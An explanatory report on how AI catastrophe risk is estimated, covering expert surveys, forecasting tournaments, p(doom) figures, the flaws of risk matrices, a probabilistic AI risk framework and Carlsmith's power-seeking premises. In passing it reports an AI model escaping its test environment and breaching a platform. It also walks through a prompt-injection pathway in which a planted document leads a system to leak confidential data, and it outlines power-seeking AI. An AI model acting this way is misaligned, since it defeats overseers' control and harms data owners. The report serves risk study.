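Five risks stayed above 10 per cent even with mitigations: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12 per cent), and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). None of the 24 fell below 5 per cent. One expert reasoned that technical fixes alone would do little about power centralization, because the companies developing AI are often also best placed to profit from it.

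The drop from 21.5 to 12 per cent is weak evidence about what policy can achieve. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, so one expert may have pictured a few company promises and another a licensing system. They also did not ask the experts which measures would work.

People rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Someone who has studied a risk for years knows more about it, but may also have chosen to study it because it worried them. The organisers could track responses to 826 direct invitations, about 20 per cent of which led to a completed survey. Other participants volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these volunteers may be more concerned than AI experts in general.

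The published percentages are also averages, which a few high answers can raise considerably. If eight experts out of ten say 5 per cent and two say 88 per cent, the average is 21.6 per cent, although the typical expert says 5. The real panel was probably less divided, but Saeri and colleagues report that their experts differed most over the probability of catastrophe. The 95 per cent intervals show only how far the average might move with a different sample of similar experts, not whether such experts are right.

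### Why eighteen risks at 10 per cent do not make 85 per cent

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the risks of the 18 catastrophes into a single chance that at least one will happen by 2030. They did not ask for the joint probability, and they think the outcomes are likely to be correlated. The combined figure would be correct only if the catastrophes were independent. In that case, if each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of avoiding all 18 would be 0.9 to the power of 18, or about 15 per cent, and the chance of at least one would be about 85 per cent.

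Correlation between the risks can greatly change the answer. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI development goes badly wrong in some general way, and that if it does, each of the 18 risks has a 50 per cent chance of becoming a catastrophe. If it doesn't go wrong, none of them does. Each risk still has a 10 per cent chance, as before, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is now just under 20 per cent.

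The categories also overlap. If AI helped someone build a biological weapon, the attack would count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Based on the panel's averages alone, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be anywhere from 21.5 per cent, the figure for the most likely risk, to 100 per cent.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale that might kill millions. But the experts' estimate also covered a $100 billion loss in which nobody died.

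### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters went through four stages of forecasting and debate, and the organisers rewarded them for persuading one another as well as for accuracy.

For long-range questions, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers, because nobody could pay out a prize for correctly predicting extinction. The idea is that if everyone works hard to find the truth, the truth is the best guess about everyone else's answer. The method may fail when evidence is scarce, because participants can then do well by guessing the conventional view.

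The two groups did not converge. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20 per cent and superforecasters put it at 9 per cent, with "catastrophe" defined as the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. For extinction, the figures were 6 and 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 and 0.38 per cent, and the experts' own estimates were spread even more widely. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the middle half of AI experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent, although they had answered the same question after months of argument.

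By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* shows that both groups did badly on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
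| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' more accurate forecasts of AI progress give some reason to prefer their higher estimates of extinction, since people who expect AI to progress slowly will tend to see less danger in it. But the experts may simply have expected more change in everything, which would have made their forecasts better for AI and worse in other fields. Both groups expected too much progress in green technology, and the experts overestimated it by more. They predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

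Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's typical member did better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that trends would continue, but taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. The check could not settle the dispute about extinction, because people who forecast well in the short run were no more or less worried about existential risk than people who forecast badly.

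### A standing panel

The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that opinions moved towards a larger impact from AI between mid-2025 and spring 2026, and that superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts. The two groups now give nearly the same odds on how much AI will change society by 2040.

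The panel may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. In April and May 2026, it forecast the longest software task that any AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. The median forecasts were between 3 and 4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR had measured one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

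A few weeks later the panel turned to catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers two possible futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The median expert gave these chances that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years:

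| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The ratio between the rows, which is fivefold for both 2050 and 2100, may be more trustworthy than the percentages, because an expert whose estimates are all ten times too high would still get the ratio right. Other errors would still distort it, such as wrongly thinking that a more capable AI is easier to control.

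### Personal estimates

The figures that reach most people come from individuals. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the company of reckless development. In response, Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, as McGreevy (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*.

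*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects estimates of "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI causes an existential disaster. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99 per cent, Elon Musk around 20 per cent, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton between 10 and 20 per cent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 10 to 25 per cent for a catastrophic outcome. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton said that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

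Hubinger's estimate at least has a stated event and a deadline. Most of the others have no deadline in Scribner's list, and "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. A person who puts the chance of losing control at any time at 20 per cent may be less worried than someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 5 per cent.

Some specialists warn of AI risk without giving a probability. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a longstanding AI safety researcher, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. This wording avoids false precision, but one listener may take "meaningful" to mean 1 per cent and another 30 per cent. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk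 vibes*, would still prefer words to numbers. Gold argues that Hubinger's job title makes "10 per cent" sound like an expert measurement, even though no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI.

That criticism is right about how audiences interpret the number, but withholding it may not leave them better informed, since a journalist would still report that a senior researcher fears extinction. Beard and colleagues suggest training people to judge how uncertain they are, as a modest improvement. A few hours can be enough for most people, but hardly anyone who publishes an estimate of existential risk mentions having had such training.

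### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

Much of it is. Here are several of the estimates side by side:

| Who | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing panel, experts | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| MIT panel | Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% |
| Standing panel, experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity, rapid progress | 2030 | 1% |
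| Standing panel, experts | The same, slow progress | 2030 | 0.08% |
| Standing panel, experts | The same, rapid progress | 2100 | 10% |
| Tournament, AI experts | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | about 2036 | over 10% |

On the standing panel, raising the threshold for harm from 50 deaths or $100 billion to the deaths of a tenth of humanity cuts the median expert's probability for 2050 from 62 per cent to between 1 and 5 per cent. Moving the deadline from 2030 to 2100 multiplies the estimated chance of a catastrophe by 10 in the rapid scenario and by 25 in the slow one. The eightfold gap between AI experts and superforecasters in the tournament is smaller, though it attracts far more attention.

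Different deadlines can also make disagreements look smaller than they are. Hubinger's 10 per cent covers 10 years, while the AI experts' 3 per cent covers about 78 years, to 2100. If the danger were the same every year, Hubinger's estimate would be about 1.05 per cent a year and the experts' about 0.04 per cent, a difference of about 27 times rather than three. Assuming a constant yearly danger is crude, since most forecasters expect the risk to depend on when much more capable systems arrive, but it is better than comparing the original percentages directly.

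The standing panel's experts gave a 62 per cent chance that the 50-death or $100 billion event will happen by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that, if it does, it will happen by 2031. Together these imply about a 16 per cent chance by 2031, although medians don't multiply exactly. The MIT panel gave 21.5 per cent to a single category of risk by 2030, with a threshold of a million deaths instead of 50. The financial thresholds are the same, so the MIT figure should be the lower one. It may be higher because the MIT scale also counted gradual losses and damage to things like democracy, while the other question required an event, or because the MIT panel was more worried. The published answers aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

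### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting as an academic activity but argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They argue on grounds of political legitimacy that a state that restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by pointing to similar past events, deriving the number from a trusted theory, or relying on their own track record, and that none of these can justify a probability of extinction from AI.

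Car insurers can estimate risk well from past events because they can look at thousands of similar drivers. For political events such as a country leaving the eurozone, the past cases are less similar. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these provides evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

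One reply is that the same gap undermines low estimates. A minister who calls the risk negligible also needs a reference class, perhaps "technologies that people worried about needlessly", and a critic can reject that choice as easily. Another reply is that some steps towards a disaster have begun to happen. In July 2026 Axios reported that an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Assessors can count such escapes, but they can't work out from the count how often an escape would end in catastrophe.

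Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, know how the frequency of impacts falls with size, and can extrapolate to collisions that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. By contrast, the risk from AI depends on how the technology will progress and how people will govern it. Both are unknown, and no physical law connects small failures to large ones. The usual response is to break the disaster into steps and estimate each, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has done for AI. Each estimate still rests on judgement rather than theory, but a sceptic can see which step to dispute.

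Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record on other subjects may not carry over to AI, just as predicting elections well doesn't make someone an authority on alien landings. They add that ordinary scoring, which compares each forecast with what happened, can't detect people who exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, and events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability, and G does too, except that G never goes below 1 per cent. F should score better, but G is wrong on only one event in a hundred, and only slightly. They calculate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 per cent chance of outscoring G on the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and about a trillion on the Brier score, which uses the squared error.

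Those numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events, so luck outweighs the difference between them. If both forecast the same events, their scores are identical on 99 per cent of them, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough on either rule. If the organisers choose only events with true chances below 1 per cent, about 1,000 are enough. Gross exaggeration can be detected with even fewer. Someone who gives 1 per cent to each of 300 unrelated events, none of which happens, has either overestimated or had luck that comes up only 5 per cent of the time. Skill at judging rare events can therefore be measured in principle, but the problem with the election forecaster remains, because skill at predicting bridge collapses and royal abdications may not transfer to AI.

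Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and in some circles a high p(doom) shows commitment to the cause. Logarithmic scoring may also push estimates up, because it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. Under this score, a forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.001 per cent or 2 per cent does best by reporting the average, about 1 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor think the median might better express the forecaster's belief. The average is still the right number for calculating expected harm, because it accounts for the 50 per cent chance that the risk is 2 per cent.

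There are also pressures toward underestimation. Both groups in the tournament underestimated AI progress. Beard and colleagues describe infectious-disease experts who at first denied that a natural disease could ever kill a billion people. Even after most had changed their minds, they refused to be quoted because they feared for their reputations. Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider reasons for underestimation, because they hold that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom carries the burden of proof. This is a political position, and someone who thinks developers should have to prove their products safe would place the burden on developers instead.

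Another difficulty, raised by a reader in a comment on the essay, is that AI risk has no natural baseline. For an asteroid, the baseline is what would happen if nobody tried to deflect it. But AI wouldn't exist without human activity, and companies work on making their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them. An estimate of 5 per cent may therefore already include a great deal of expected safety work, and it would no longer be correct if people relaxed because it was low. Forecasts for specified futures, like those of the MIT study and the standing panel, reduce this problem but don't remove it when they describe the future in only one sentence.

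Forecasts can still be useful where outcomes arrive soon and are clearly defined. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI's abilities and economic effects. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus goes further in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* and argues that stated probabilities complement scenario planning and let others track who has been right about AI progress. That track record is only indirect evidence of how reliable someone's extinction forecasts are, and the tournament's results so far suggest that it is weak evidence.

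Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development, and should choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do good on balance even if the risk is negligible. Another reader replied that, because the risk is uncertain, policies should also do good on balance if it is high. The difference matters for precautions that have no benefit other than reducing the risk. For example, a safeguard that costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the chance of a $10 trillion disaster is worth buying if that chance is above 1 per cent. A government that rejects the safeguard is acting as though the chance is lower, even if it has made no estimate. A government that funds only measures worth having at negligible risk will make the same choices as one that is sure the risk is negligible.

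## Risk matrices, rankings and combined scores

After estimating the likelihood and severity of each risk, assessors still have to decide which risk to deal with first. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives expected harm, but many organisations lack the numbers to do this or don't trust them. Instead, they sort each risk into a likelihood band and a severity band, then read a rating off a grid called a risk matrix. This method works adequately for floods and power cuts, but it can rank human extinction below a train crash.

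### How a register arrives at a rating

A risk register lists an organisation's risks, usually with a likelihood, severity, rating and responsible person for each. Many registers are based on the process described in ISO 31000, in which an organisation identifies its risks, analyses them, compares them with its own criteria, and treats the ones it finds too large. The standard prescribes no scale, so one company may rate a risk "high" and another may rate the same risk "medium". ISO/IEC 23894 adapts the process to AI.

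Organisations that follow the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prioritise AI risks by likelihood and impact. The framework defines no bands for either, and each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, object that NIST's framework and the ISO standards for AI concentrate on an organisation's procedures, tend to defer to developers' priorities and do little to quantify risks to society. Two developers could faithfully follow NIST's framework, or the same ISO standard, and give the same model different ratings.

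The UK's National Risk Register is more specific. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the current edition has 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. For each, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They estimate the chance of it happening within five years, or within two years for deliberate attacks, because malicious threats change faster. They also score its impact on seven dimensions, such as human welfare, essential services and the economy. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that they combine these into one score. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* gives the lowest and highest bands for deaths, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the limit for "moderate".

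| Score | Likelihood | Impact | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 |

A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. The national register plots such pairs on a grid. Local bodies may also rate each cell of the grid. Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026) uses the same likelihood bands and gives every cell one of four ratings from "low" to "critical".

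AI has no entry of its own on the national risk matrix. The UK government classes it as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, and covers it with 25 others in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025). In February 2026, the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the reply of the minister, Dan Jarvis, that the government kept all risks under review. He also pointed to the chronic risks analysis. The edition of the register published that July still classed AI as chronic. That label suits a slow loss of jobs better than an AI system that escapes and shuts down the power grid, which would be an emergency like a storm.

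AI affects the register indirectly. Officials estimate the likelihood of an attack by weighing the attackers' intent and capability against the target's vulnerability. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) similarly considers threat, vulnerability and consequence, and describes how AI makes people who already intend to attack computer systems more capable of doing so. But if AI raised the two-year chance of a serious cyberattack from 6 to 20 per cent, the likelihood score would still be 4.

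The worst-case rule also excludes part of the risk from scoring. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a pandemic that kills 200,000 people in the UK and a 0.01 per cent chance of one that kills all 70 million. Officials would probably exclude the deadlier one as a highly unlikely extreme, although it adds 7,000 expected deaths to the other's 20,000. The rule makes sense for planning hospital beds and stockpiles, which would not help if everyone died, but it is a poor basis for deciding how much to spend on prevention.

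### A grid that puts 100 deaths above 8 billion

Many organisations multiply the two scores to get a single number. Here are two invented risks over five years, scored with the UK's bands:

| | Train crash | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10% | 0.1% |
| Deaths | 100 | 8 billion |
| Likelihood × impact | 4 × 3 = 12 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Expected deaths | 10 | 8 million |

The crash scores more than twice as high, although extinction has 800,000 times as many expected deaths. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) proved that matrices can give the smaller risk the higher rating, an error known as rank reversal. A major cause is range compression, in which very different risks share a score. For example, a 0.1 per cent chance of an attack that kills 1,001 people scores 5, the same as extinction, though its expected harm is about one death. Cox found that a typical matrix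 can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten.

A matrix can do worse than a coin toss when the more severe risks are also the less likely ones, as disasters usually are. For example, a grid might have two bands on each axis, with severity measured from 0 to 1 as a share of the worst possible loss. A risk is "low" if its probability and severity are both under 0.5, and "medium" if only one is above 0.5.

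| Probability | Severity | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Medium |

The "low" risk is four times as large as either "medium" one. Whenever each risk's probability and severity add up to 0.75, every "medium" risk is smaller than every "low" one. Someone who followed the ratings would choose wrongly every time, compared with half the time for a coin toss.

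Cox also argued that an organisation can't work out from ratings how to spend its money on safeguards. Suppose one safeguard cuts the chance of a cyberattack from 20 to 6 per cent, and another cuts the chance of an equally harmful attack from 5.5 to 4.5 per cent. The first attack's likelihood score stays at 4, while the second's falls from 4 to 3. A manager whose target is a lower score will therefore buy the second safeguard, even though it reduces the chance of an attack by only one-fourteenth as much.

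Different people can also put the same risk in different bands. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po, who found that people interpret verbal descriptions very differently even when given guidelines. Percentage bands like the UK's avoid this problem for likelihood, but they don't help an assessor who must choose one severity band for an AI disaster that might kill fifty people or fifty million.

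The way an organisation numbers the bands can change how risks rank. SPE, the professional society for petroleum engineers, published a summary of a review of 30 papers on risk matrices in the oil industry. Some matrices gave the worst outcomes the highest scores and others gave them the lowest, and this choice could reverse the ranking. If 1 is the worst score instead of 5, the crash scores 2 × 3 = 6 and extinction scores 5 × 1 = 5. A lower product is now worse, so extinction ranks above the crash, although neither risk has changed cells.

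### Can better bands repair the grid?

One suggested fix is to use logarithmic bands, in which each band is a fixed multiple of the one before. The UK already does this. Each likelihood band starts at five times the level of the one below, and each band for deaths starts at roughly five times the level of the one below. Multiplying scores on such scales is a mistake. A step up either scale multiplies expected harm by about five, so the scores should be added, just as logarithms are added to multiply numbers.

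Adding the likelihood and impact scores still ranks the crash (4 + 3 = 7) above extinction (1 + 5 = 6), so the impact scale also has to continue beyond 1,000 deaths. If each new band is again five times as large, 8 billion deaths falls in band 14, and extinction scores 1 + 14 = 15 against 7 for the crash. When every band spans a factor of five and has both an upper and a lower limit, a smaller risk can still outrank a larger one, but only if their expected harms differ by less than a factor of five.

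The likelihood scale needs the same treatment. Its bottom band holds everything under 0.2 per cent, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction and a one-in-a-billion chance get the same score. Experts may not be able to judge impact finely enough to use fourteen or more bands, but wider bands at the top bring back the compression seen in the top level of the MIT expert study's severity scale.

A separate tier for extinction, like the one at the top of the Lancet Commission's pyramid, ensures that a low product of likelihood and severity never hides such a risk. But by itself it ranks any chance of extinction above any other disaster. An asteroid with a one-in-ten-million chance of killing everyone would outrank a 10 per cent chance of a pandemic with 100 million deaths, although the expected deaths are 800 for the asteroid and 10 million for the pandemic. The tier therefore needs a minimum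 probability for entry, and whoever sets that minimum still has to estimate very small probabilities. The tier works best as a procedural rule that any plausible route to extinction gets a full analysis, whatever its score.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Priority Risk View* plots each of the 24 risks in the MIT expert study as a point instead of sorting them into bands, with expected severity on one axis and the likelihood of significant harm on the other. A line connects each risk's point under business as usual to its point with mitigations, so the chart shows even improvements too small to move a risk into a different cell of a matrix. But both coordinates are calculated from the same five probabilities. A higher chance of severe harm therefore moves a point both up and to the right, and a reader who treats the axes as independent will count it twice.

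### A probabilistic assessment for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a nonprofit project, adapted probabilistic risk assessment to general-purpose AI. Engineers use this method for nuclear plants and spacecraft. The adapted framework still ends in a matrix, but assessors do most of the work before that step.

Assessors start with a taxonomy of hazards based on four kinds of "aspect" of an AI system:

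- capabilities, such as planning;
- domain knowledge, such as virology;
- affordances, meaning the inputs, tools and surroundings that let the system act, such as internet access;
- impact domains, the parts of people's lives, society and nature where harm occurs.

Assessors take each aspect in turn, imagine it at the highest level plausible for the system while the others stay fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider both competence, where the system succeeds at something dangerous, such as designing a new weapon, and incompetence, where it fails at something useful, such as advising a government in a crisis. In deeper assessments, they also look at pairs of aspects, since a model with expert hacking knowledge is more dangerous if it also has privileged access to a network.

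The assessors then describe a risk pathway, the chain of events from an aspect of the system to a harm. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can add outside documents to its knowledge base. An attacker plants a document that contains hidden instructions. The system stores it, retrieves it later while answering a routine query, and follows the instructions by sending confidential data to an outsider. Assessors can build such a chain forwards from the system or backwards from the harm, using event trees and fault trees.

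Next they estimate how likely the whole chain is. Suppose the harm is an attack on a power grid that kills 2,000 people. An assessor might give a 50 per cent chance that the system has the necessary skill, a 20 per cent chance that someone misuses it if so, and a 3 per cent chance that the misuse causes the disaster. The product is 0.3 per cent. The assessor looks up that probability and the number of deaths in a table of risk levels from 0 to 9, part of which is shown here:

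| Probability | 20+ deaths | 700+ | 40,000+ | 3.5 million+ | 500 million+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

The grid attack is at level 5. If the assessor's last estimate is ten times too high or too low, the level changes by only one. Wisakanto and colleagues chose such broad bands because they think exact probabilities for unprecedented events give a false impression of precision.

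For every scenario, the assessors log their assumptions, the quality of the evidence, possible biases, and how much the result would change if a critical assumption were wrong. If testers got past a safety filter in 30 per cent of their attempts, for example, the assessors would enter this as partial evidence for one step of a pathway and explain how closely the test conditions resemble real use. They also log the period the assessment covers and the system version.

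Finally, a spreadsheet produces a report card with the highest risk level found for each group of aspects and for the system as a whole. It can also sort the scenarios into six kinds of damage to society, such as the breakdown of governance or the failure of critical infrastructure. When estimates diverge, teams compare their reasons and use the highest estimate if they still disagree. Wisakanto and colleagues use maximums so that averaging cannot dilute a severe risk. This is sensible for a warning system, but the resulting levels tend to be higher than best estimates.

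### What the risk levels hide

The framework handles the earlier comparison correctly, placing the train crash at level 5 and extinction at level 8, because its severity scale extends to 500 million deaths and its likelihood scale goes far below 0.2 per cent.

Cox's results still apply to it, however. A 20 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths is at level 7, while a 0.05 per cent chance of 400 million deaths is at level 6, although its expected harm is 1,000 times as great (200,000 deaths against 200). The reversal occurs because the second-highest severity band runs from 3.5 million deaths to 500 million. The levels distinguish least between risks at the top of the scale, where level 9 includes both a 10 per cent chance of 3.5 million deaths (350,000 expected deaths) and a 50 per cent chance of extinction (4 billion).

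Taking the maximum also makes the result depend on how finely the assessors divide their scenarios. Suppose they list 100 independent ways a system could cause a disaster that kills 2,000 people, each with a probability of 0.5 per cent. Every scenario is at level 5, so the report card shows 5. But the chance of at least one such disaster is 39 per cent, and a team that had described them all as one scenario would have reported level 7. The spreadsheet also produces a matrix that counts the scenarios in each cell. *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, the PRA for AI project's website, recommends always reading this matrix alongside the report card. Anyone who does this would notice the 100 entries.

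Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that different assessors may assign different levels, and that the examples in the tables may keep people from imagining more unusual possibilities. The levels are therefore more useful for comparing two versions of one system, when the same team assesses both in the same way, than for deciding whether a particular level is safe.

### Rankings and indices without probabilities

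The World Economic Forum ranks global risks each year by surveying perceptions. For its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), more than 1,300 experts judged risks for 2026, the years to 2028 and the years to 2036. Geoeconomic confrontation, in which states use trade and finance as weapons, came first for 2026. 3E, a company that tracks regulation, reports that 18 per cent of respondents named it as the biggest current risk. That figure is a share of votes, not an estimate of a crisis's probability or size. If every respondent thought AI was the second-biggest risk, AI would get no votes and finish last.

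The World Economic Forum's survey uses severity scores for the longer periods. Adverse outcomes of AI rose further in rank between the short and the long term than any of the other 32 risks. This suggests that experts see AI as mainly a problem for later, but it doesn't show how much worse they expect it to get. If they gave AI the same severity score for both periods and lowered their scores for twenty risks that had ranked above it, AI could climb up to twenty places without anyone expecting it to get worse. The ranking is good evidence of what worries influential people, and a government could use it to see which subjects get little attention.

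Additive indices score the AI system instead of the harm. Smith and Leiss (2026), in *The CASX Framework*, rate systems on four dimensions:

- capability, the ability to solve new problems in many fields without specific training;
- autonomy, how far the system pursues goals and carries out long plans without a person's approval;
- scale, how widely people deploy it and how much computing power it uses;
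- access, its connections to infrastructure, financial networks or machinery.

They give five stars for capability to OpenAI's o3, five for autonomy to Claude 4.5 with its developer tools, and five for scale to DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. *What Should Governments Do?*, the companion website to their book, presents the index as a better trigger for regulation than "intelligence" because regulators can observe all four properties. This is an advantage over a probability of extinction, which nobody can observe.

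But adding scores lets strength in one dimension make up for weakness in another. Suppose a regulator adds the stars. A system with five stars each for capability, autonomy and scale but only one for access gets 16, and so does a system with four stars in everything. If a disaster requires all four properties together, the second system is more dangerous, and multiplying the stars would show it (256 against 125). If a system with little access could talk its users into giving it more, the sum might be more accurate. The right formula depends on how the disaster would happen, and an index leaves that out. Five-star scales also have a ceiling, so the more capable models that have appeared since o3 can't score above five. Eight to Late points out that range compression affects any scoring method that uses ranges, so replacing a matrix with an index does not remove the problem.

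### When a matrix is good enough

Matrices remain popular because they are cheap, easy to understand and need little data. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* reports the argument that decision makers in a crisis are more likely to use a simple, transparent ranking than a full calculation. The paper still advises against relying on such rankings for security threats, partly because they conceal the difference when one risk is orders of magnitude larger than the others. Talbot, a risk practitioner who defends matrices, emphasises that Cox himself concluded that people should use them with caution and explain the judgements behind them. Talbot also criticises the one table of consequences in Cox's paper as a poor example. Better descriptions would reduce disagreements about which band a risk belongs in, but they can't prevent the reversals, which follow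 from the arithmetic of the bands.

Risk matrices also let analysts cover more scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. A developer with 200 possible misuse scenarios and three analysts can't model every scenario in detail. The analysts could place them all on a grid in a few days and then study the worst 20 properly. If they use the grid only to choose what to study, a wrong rating wastes some of their time or delays their work on a scenario that deserved attention sooner.

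The defence of matrices holds when the bands are wide enough to cover the differences between the risks, when no important risk falls into an open-ended band, and when someone goes back to the underlying estimates before spending money. A hospital that compares power cuts, floods and staff shortages can usually meet these conditions. A list that runs from AI-assisted fraud to extinction meets them only if the analysts separately examine every scenario in the top severity band, however low its score. The low cost of a matrix is also a weak argument for using one to decide whether to release a new frontier model, because a developer that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training can afford a more careful estimate.

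## Breaking the case for existential catastrophe into premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out six premises that, if all true, imply an existential catastrophe by 2070. Multiplying their probabilities gives an estimate of how likely that catastrophe is.

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. They plan using a model of the world, and they are strategically aware, meaning that this model includes what they could do with more power over people. Carlsmith worries that faulty objectives would lead such systems to seek power in ways nobody intended.

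| Premise | Chance, if all earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that wouldn't seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failure: some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
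| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

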